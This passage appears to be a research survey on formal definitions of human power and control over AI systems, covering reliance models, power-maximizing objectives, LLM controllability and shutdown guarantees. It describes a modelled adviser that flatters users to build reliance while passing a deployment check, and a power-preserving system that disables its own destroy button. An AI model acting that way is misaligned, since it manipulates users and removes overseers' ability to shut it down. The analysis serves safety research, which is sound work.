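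ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(m_t)(1 − ε_t)

Here η(m_t) measures how strongly the message m_t builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε_t is there because a message can only reduce the independence that remains. For example, if η = 0.03 for every message and δ = 0.01, reliance approaches 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75.

The person's power is what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For a utility function u, a current state x and a level of reliance ε, it is

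W_u(x, ε) = max over the person's strategies of [min over the adviser's strategies of the expected value of u]

This calculation holds ε fixed. The person may randomize but can't base their choices on the content of the messages. Oberman defines power as the collection of these values, one for each possible u, so the definition needs no assumption about which goals are likely.

More reliance never increases this power. If ε ≤ ε′, then W_u(x, ε′) ≤ W_u(x, ε) for every u. The proof uses an assumption Oberman calls Echo, that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone, with the same effects. An adviser with influence ε′ can then use its extra influence to recommend whatever the person was about to do, so it can bring about everything a less influential adviser could, including the worst case.

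The result allows power to stay the same. It can fail without the Echo assumption, because if every possible message led to a better outcome than the person could achieve alone, more reliance would raise the guarantee. But Echo is a reasonable assumption for a language model, which can produce almost any recommendation.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

In Oberman's worked example, the person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy alternative worth 0. Without the adviser, the person always does the hard task. The adviser can recommend the easy alternative, so the person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round.

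The adviser tries to maximize the person's approval, which rises with reliance because people who already defer to an adviser rate the same answer more highly. In each round it can simply answer or send a flattering message that builds reliance. The flattering message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 and converts 1 percent of the remaining independence into reliance. Every 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. The adviser discounts future approval by a factor of 0.95 per round. Reliance doesn't fade during a session and returns to zero when the session ends.

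A flattering message gains the most in the first round, when the most rounds remain. In a fifteen-round session it improves the fourteen later rounds, for a gain of 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097. This is less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message, so the adviser that earns the most approval never cultivates reliance. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, which makes flattery worthwhile.

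If sessions never ended, the same adviser would flatter the person for 64 rounds, until reliance reached about 0.47, and then switch to plain answers. By that point the person could guarantee only about 0.53 per round. The more patient the adviser, the later it stops flattering, and in the limit the person becomes completely reliant. Oberman chose the parameters for illustration, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how long a real chat session can safely last. The example still shows that the same adviser, with the same objective, can be harmless in short sessions and harmful in longer ones.

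### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman compares three safeguards and distinguishes two kinds of loss. The person may have less power to guarantee good results from now on, or the adviser may already have steered them into a worse situation.

| | Limits the loss of guaranteed value | Removes the incentive to cultivate reliance | Undoes earlier steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at deployment | no | no | no |
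| Cap on reliance, enforced from outside | yes | not in general | no |
| Regular memory resets | not in general | yes, if frequent enough | no |

The check at deployment confirms that reliance starts low and that no message can shift behavior by more than the current level of reliance. The second condition always holds, because advice affects behavior only when the person follows it. The adviser can therefore pass the check in every round while reliance keeps rising.

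A cap works better. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, a cap of ε̄ limits the loss of guaranteed value to ε̄/(1 − γ)². This bound is weak for long horizons. At γ = 0.95, the person can get at most 20 in total, and a cap of 5 percent gives a bound of 20 on the loss, so the bound is useful only when the cap is below 5 percent.

A cap also can't repair earlier damage. Suppose the adviser recommends an irreversible mistake in every round, and the person follows its advice 5 percent of the time. The chance that the person avoids the mistake for 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent.

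Resets remove the incentive to flatter by ending the relationship before the adviser can benefit from it, but they don't limit reliance within a session. If each message could convert 20 percent of the remaining independence into reliance, reliance could rise from zero to 96 percent by the last of fifteen rounds. Both safeguards also make the adviser less useful, because a cap limits helpful advice too and resets erase memories that would have improved its advice.

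The model leaves out several other ways in which advice affects people:

- Advice may change what a person wants. Oberman holds the person's goals fixed and leaves this to later work.
- A person may use advice without following it, for example by inferring from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and choosing a third route. Such a person can guarantee at least as much as the one in the model, but whether this power also declines steadily with reliance is an open question.
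- Skills may decay with disuse. Neither a cap nor a reset prevents this, because the person's unassisted choices get worse.
- Reliance is a single number, although people may trust an adviser about routes and not about medicine. It also doesn't depend on how good the advice is.

The cap must come from outside the relationship, which may be hard to arrange if the officials who enforce it rely on AI advice themselves.

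### Human power as an objective

Instead of limiting an AI system's influence, designers could instruct it to increase people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose such an objective. The system doesn't try to learn what a person wants. It considers many possible goals, estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve each goal g, and measures power in bits as

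W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power.

To estimate V(g), the system assumes that the person plans for the worst action the system hasn't ruled out. It then calculates what this cautious person would achieve given what it will actually do. In the shutdown tables, let the two goals be "off" and "run", and suppose the person is rational but picks at random between equally good options. The system in fact always works if allowed.

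| What the system could still do | V(off) | V(run) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| decline, work if allowed or run regardless | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| decline or work if allowed | 1 | 1/2 | 0.32 bits |
| only work if allowed | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

In the first row, neither "stop" nor "allow" guarantees anything, so the person has no reason to prefer either. In the second, the person can rely on "stop", and in the third, on both. The system does the same thing in all three cases, but committing to that behavior increases the person's power. Heitzig and Potham included the cautious planning to give the system an incentive to commit, not because they think people really plan this way.

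The measure therefore includes a worst case, but the final score sums over goals under expected behavior. A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the formulas from axioms and replaces the cautious person with whatever model of human behavior the designers supply. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time. By the paper's formula, asking once for confirmation raises the discounted probability that the person gets what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the delay.

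A sum over goals can increase even if the person loses a particular power. Heitzig and Potham consider a system that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. It usually leaves the pause button enabled, but disables it if the person is too likely to press one of the buttons or if the system's help is too valuable. A system built to preserve human power would thus remove permanent shutdown from the person's forceable sets. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since it happens only when total human power increases by their measure. But losing the destroy button is a serious problem if the measure or the system's model of the world is wrong, because that is when people would most need it.

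Adding up power can also hide losses to particular people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment, measured by how much information the user's actions carry about future states. They compared a bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, it was lower in 27 to 96 percent of the environments. For instance, an assistant might push a box out of the user's way and into the bystander's. The user and bystander followed fixed rules in these experiments, so the results don't show what happens when bystanders adapt.

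Heitzig and Potham try to prevent such trades by giving extra weight to people with little power. With their suggested settings, the loss from reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain for one other person who already has at least 1 bit. This protects a person's last binary choice from that trade, but doesn't specify which choice that will be.

### Can users steer a language model?

In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, a system is controllable if the right sequence of inputs can take it from any starting state to any target state. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) applies this definition to language models, with prompts as the inputs. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model almost certain to produce that sentence or an equivalent one within a limited number of steps.

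The input may depend on the starting state, so controllability doesn't require a single input that works from every state. The hallway light in MATCHING is controllable in this sense because, whatever Bob chooses, Alice has a choice that puts the light in the state she wants. She still controls nothing in the Cartesian frames sense.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates which outputs users can reach by sampling opening messages and requests, letting the conversation run for several turns and recording the results. Because few models are controllable from every starting point, the paper also defines a weaker property that requires a target to be reachable from at least a chosen share of starting points, such as 90 percent.

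In one test, the user asked for a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1 and gave the model feedback after each attempt. Without examples, none of three small models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Larger models did better, but with a single turn and no examples, even a model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random levels. Results differed on other tasks, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number.

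These are small models, so the scores don't describe the best current systems. The method applies to any model, but its guarantees are limited. Suppose we sort outputs into "safe" and "unsafe" and want to be 95 percent confident of seeing every category that occurs in at least 1 percent of samples. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, 368 samples are enough. A model could pass this test and still produce an unsafe output once in a thousand samples, or whenever it gets a prompt that the test is very unlikely to draw. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees don't carry over to a different choice of inputs.

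More controllability for users can also mean less control for developers. If users can steer a model to every possible meaning, its developers can't guarantee that it never expresses a harmful one. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) approach the problem from the developers' side and argue that, because no training process can anticipate every situation, a separate controller should monitor the model while it runs and correct it. Such a controller could in principle keep the output within a safe set, but whoever designs it would hold that power, and that may not be the user.

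The definitions compare as follows.

| Source | What people should be able to do | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Forceable sets | obtain "off" whatever the system does | guarantee |
| Oberman | secure a value whatever the adviser says, at a fixed level of reliance | guarantee |
| Carey and Everitt | obtain a shutdown on request, given the system's actual strategy | response to known behavior |
| Cheng and colleagues | steer the output to a target from most starting points | response to behavior observed in samples |
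| Heitzig and Potham | achieve many possible goals, given a model of everyone's behavior | total over goals |
| Yang and colleagues | influence future states, given everyone's strategies | average over situations |

### Are worst-case guarantees too strict?

Almost any capable system could ignore an instruction to stop, so a test based on the worst case may fail systems that would never do so. We don't usually hold people to this standard. A patient can't force a surgeon to put down the scalpel, but few patients would say this means they have lost all control over the operation.

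In an extreme version of this case in Oberman's model, the adviser always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person then gets the full value of 1 in every round, but their guaranteed value under the measure is still 1 − ε. Limiting reliance on such an adviser would protect the person from a loss that never happens.

Guaranteed shutdown can also be dangerous. Carey and Everitt mention that simply switching off a system that runs an electricity network could do great harm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that different shutdown behavior may be desirable in different circumstances, and limits the shutdown problem to specified circumstances. In those, for example, a system must not try to prevent shutdown requests. The paper also allows the system to encourage a shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

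Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers a reply from political philosophy. It defends freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. The classic example is a slave with a kind master. For this reason, Oberman takes the minimum over all possible messages, and concludes about the benevolent adviser that "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". The person would have no protection if the adviser changed, for instance after an update. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, and that protecting their freedom requires ways to hold the more powerful party to account.

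This reply justifies a worst-case test, but not necessarily one that covers everything the system could physically do. Pettit objects to arbitrary power, so it matters whether anyone else can check the system's power. We can include anyone who can as a player in the table. If an operator can cut the electricity, the person and the operator can together force "off", even if the system ignores the stop request. The person still depends on the operator, but no longer on whether the system complies.

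How much we give up for the guarantee also depends on how we obtain it. If a system would never ignore a stop, removing its ability to ignore one doesn't change its behavior, but does restore {off} to the person's list. The objection is weak here because nothing useful is lost. It is much stronger against a cap on reliance, which removes good advice along with bad.

People also don't need to be able to guarantee every outcome. In SHUTDOWN, the person can't make the system run without its cooperation, which is acceptable if a refusal only causes a delay. But they need to be able to guarantee "off" if an unwanted run could do permanent harm. For the electricity network, people might instead need to guarantee that the outcome is in the set {running safely, handed over to human operators}, because "off" may be one of the outcomes they most need to prevent.
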